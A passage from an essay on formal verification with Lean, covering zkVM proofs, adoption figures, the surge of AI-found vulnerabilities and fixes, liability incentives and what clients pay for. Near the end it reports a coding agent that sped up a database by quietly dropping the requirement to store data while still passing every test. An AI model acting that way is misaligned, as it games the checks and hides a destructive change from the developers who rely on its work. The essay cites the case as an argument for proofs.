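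Most of this work isn't protecting anyone's money yet. Hicks (2026), who leads it, describes verifying zkVM components before they are deployed, in a system that is still "large, complex, and unstable". The Ethereum Foundation (2025) expected verification to reach its full potential only once the designs had settled. Some components have complete proofs, such as arithmetic circuits in the zkVM SP1, which Nethermind verified in Lean with SP1's developer. Even full verification would not prevent every attack. As CC notes, proving addition correct does not stop a flash-loan attack, in which someone borrows a huge sum for a single transaction to exploit a badly designed contract.

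Ethereum is good evidence that people will pay for proofs when the specification is exact and a bug could be both ruinous and hard to trace. Few industries meet all these conditions.

### What a quarter of a million installations measure

According to Lean's website in June 2026, the tool had more than 250,000 unique installations, and over 9,000 projects on GitHub depended on it. The first figure adds 143,000 installations of an extension for the editor VS Code to 107,000 from Open VSX, a store that serves similar editors. Someone who uses two editors may be counted twice, and the total includes mathematicians and students as well as software engineers. The GitHub projects can be products, homework exercises or abandoned experiments.

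The figures also exclude agents that run Lean without an editor and people who use other verification tools. They show a lot of interest, but they don't measure how many verified programs are in use. The world has tens of millions of programmers, so even if every installation belonged to a different programmer, Lean would have reached at most about 1% of them.

An experiment from October suggests what those programmers would find. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a complete blogging site in Lean, following a standard exercise that comes with its own tests. The site passed the tests, which was the definition of success, but only a few parts of it have proofs. Most of the work was ordinary engineering, and the developer called Lean "somewhat" ready for production.

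Surveys offer little evidence on whether cheaper proofs would lead to wide use. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people at nine organizations in US aerospace, including NASA and Boeing. The organizers chose people known to have an interest in formal methods or experience with them, and the need for training was a major theme of their answers. The survey is undated but lists Rockwell Collins, which another company bought in 2018, so it almost certainly predates AI that could write useful proofs.

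Some developers now use formal methods without learning them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize part of the company's own software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct.

Professional auditors have reached a similar position. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that the firm uses Lean and cvc5 to look for violations, which its auditors then trace back to the original code. They also learn from building the formal model what it leaves out, such as network code, so they know where to look by hand. The firm rarely promises more than this, because an audit lasts a few weeks, the client's code keeps changing, and the specification is often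 incomplete.

This may be how most programmers first benefit from formal methods. It falls short of the everyday use Kleppmann predicted, because nobody approves a specification and people still have to read the code.

### More flaws than fixes

AI has made proofs more urgent by making bugs easier to find. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A separate tracker counted slightly fewer for 2026, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

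Attacks have increased too, but it is unclear by how much. VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would mean that the number exploited has roughly doubled. Cisco's security researchers found that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). They expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code, but Google expects AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

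Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 entries in early November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 entries and 15 fixes since September.

Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It is fairer to compare 217 with the 4,866 further flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a figure from VulnCheck's review, covered in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers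 Few Fixes* (2026). On that basis, maintainers had fixed about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products privately, so their fixes don't appear in the ledger. Some reports are also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders who only patch will lose, because an attacker needs just one exploitable bug. A proof of memory safety would end reports of memory-safety bugs, but volunteer maintainers who are too busy to review patches are also too busy to learn Lean. Proofs about compiled code, like Anthropic's, are promising because outsiders can produce them, and maintainers have to change their code only if a proof reveals a bug.

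### Who pays for a bug

More attacks make proofs more valuable, but mostly to users, while developers decide whether to verify. Cheaper proofs don't change this. In the hypothetical component of 10,000 lines, verification cost 250 person-days once proofs had become 100 times cheaper. Suppose that its bugs would cost everybody together the equivalent of 1,000 person-days. Verification is then clearly worthwhile for society, but a developer who bears 10% of the damage would spend 250 days to save 100. The developer breaks even only when bearing 25%. Other changes would lower that share:

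| Situation | Share of the damage at which the developer breaks even |
|---|---|
| Proofs 100 times cheaper | 25% |
| Proofs free | 20% |
| Proofs 100 times cheaper, specification half the work | 15% |
| Proofs 100 times cheaper, attacks double the damage | 12.5% |

None of these is enough for a developer who pays for 10% of the damage. In that case, rules that make developers pay for more of it could increase the use of verification more than better provers would.

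The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects even if they weren't negligent. Member states must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. However, it protects individuals rather than companies, and a manufacturer can respond with more testing or insurance instead of proofs.

A few rules give developers a direct reason to use proofs. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international security certification, requires formal methods, and a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software lets developers replace some tests with proofs. These rules are much older than AI-written proofs and apply to a small part of the world's software. Insurers could also encourage proof by offering discounts for verified software, but it is unclear whether any do. They pay for successful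 attacks rather than recorded flaws, so the smaller rise in exploited flaws matters more to them than the 100,000 total.

### What clients buy

Mike Dodds's sales calls suggest that developers often don't want to pay for correctness. In the Galois essay on selling formal methods, he writes that many have already "priced in" their bugs, even when they build things that fly or drive. One of his colleagues spoke to a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems. The company believed its products were already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability didn't win or lose it any sales. But it cared a great deal about compliance testing. Its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand, which delayed releases, and it couldn't sell the product without them.

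A prover that produced the evidence regulators ask for might sell better than one marketed as reducing bugs. But Dodds warns that certification often requires particular kinds of tests, so proofs may add to the work instead of replacing testing.

Dodds also found that clients want results early. A few tests can find a bug on the first day, while a large proof yields little until the main theorem is proved. The effort a proof will take is also hard to predict. When Galois verified AWS's encryption library, extending a proof from certain fixed key sizes to any size took nearly as much work as the first proof. Because tests and code review are cheap, Dodds often had to tell clients to start there. Unlike almost all software, the encryption library had already been through years of audits.

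AI weakens some of these objections. Cherny's 16 sets of fixes came almost at once, and a company that abandons a failed proof now loses some computing time instead of months of an expert's salary. But AI also makes tests cheaper, and it doesn't give a company a reason to care about correctness if its customers don't.

Speed may be easier to sell. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed every test. With a proof that the data survives, a company could let agents try much riskier optimizations. Agents already optimize the verified compression library lean-zip this way.
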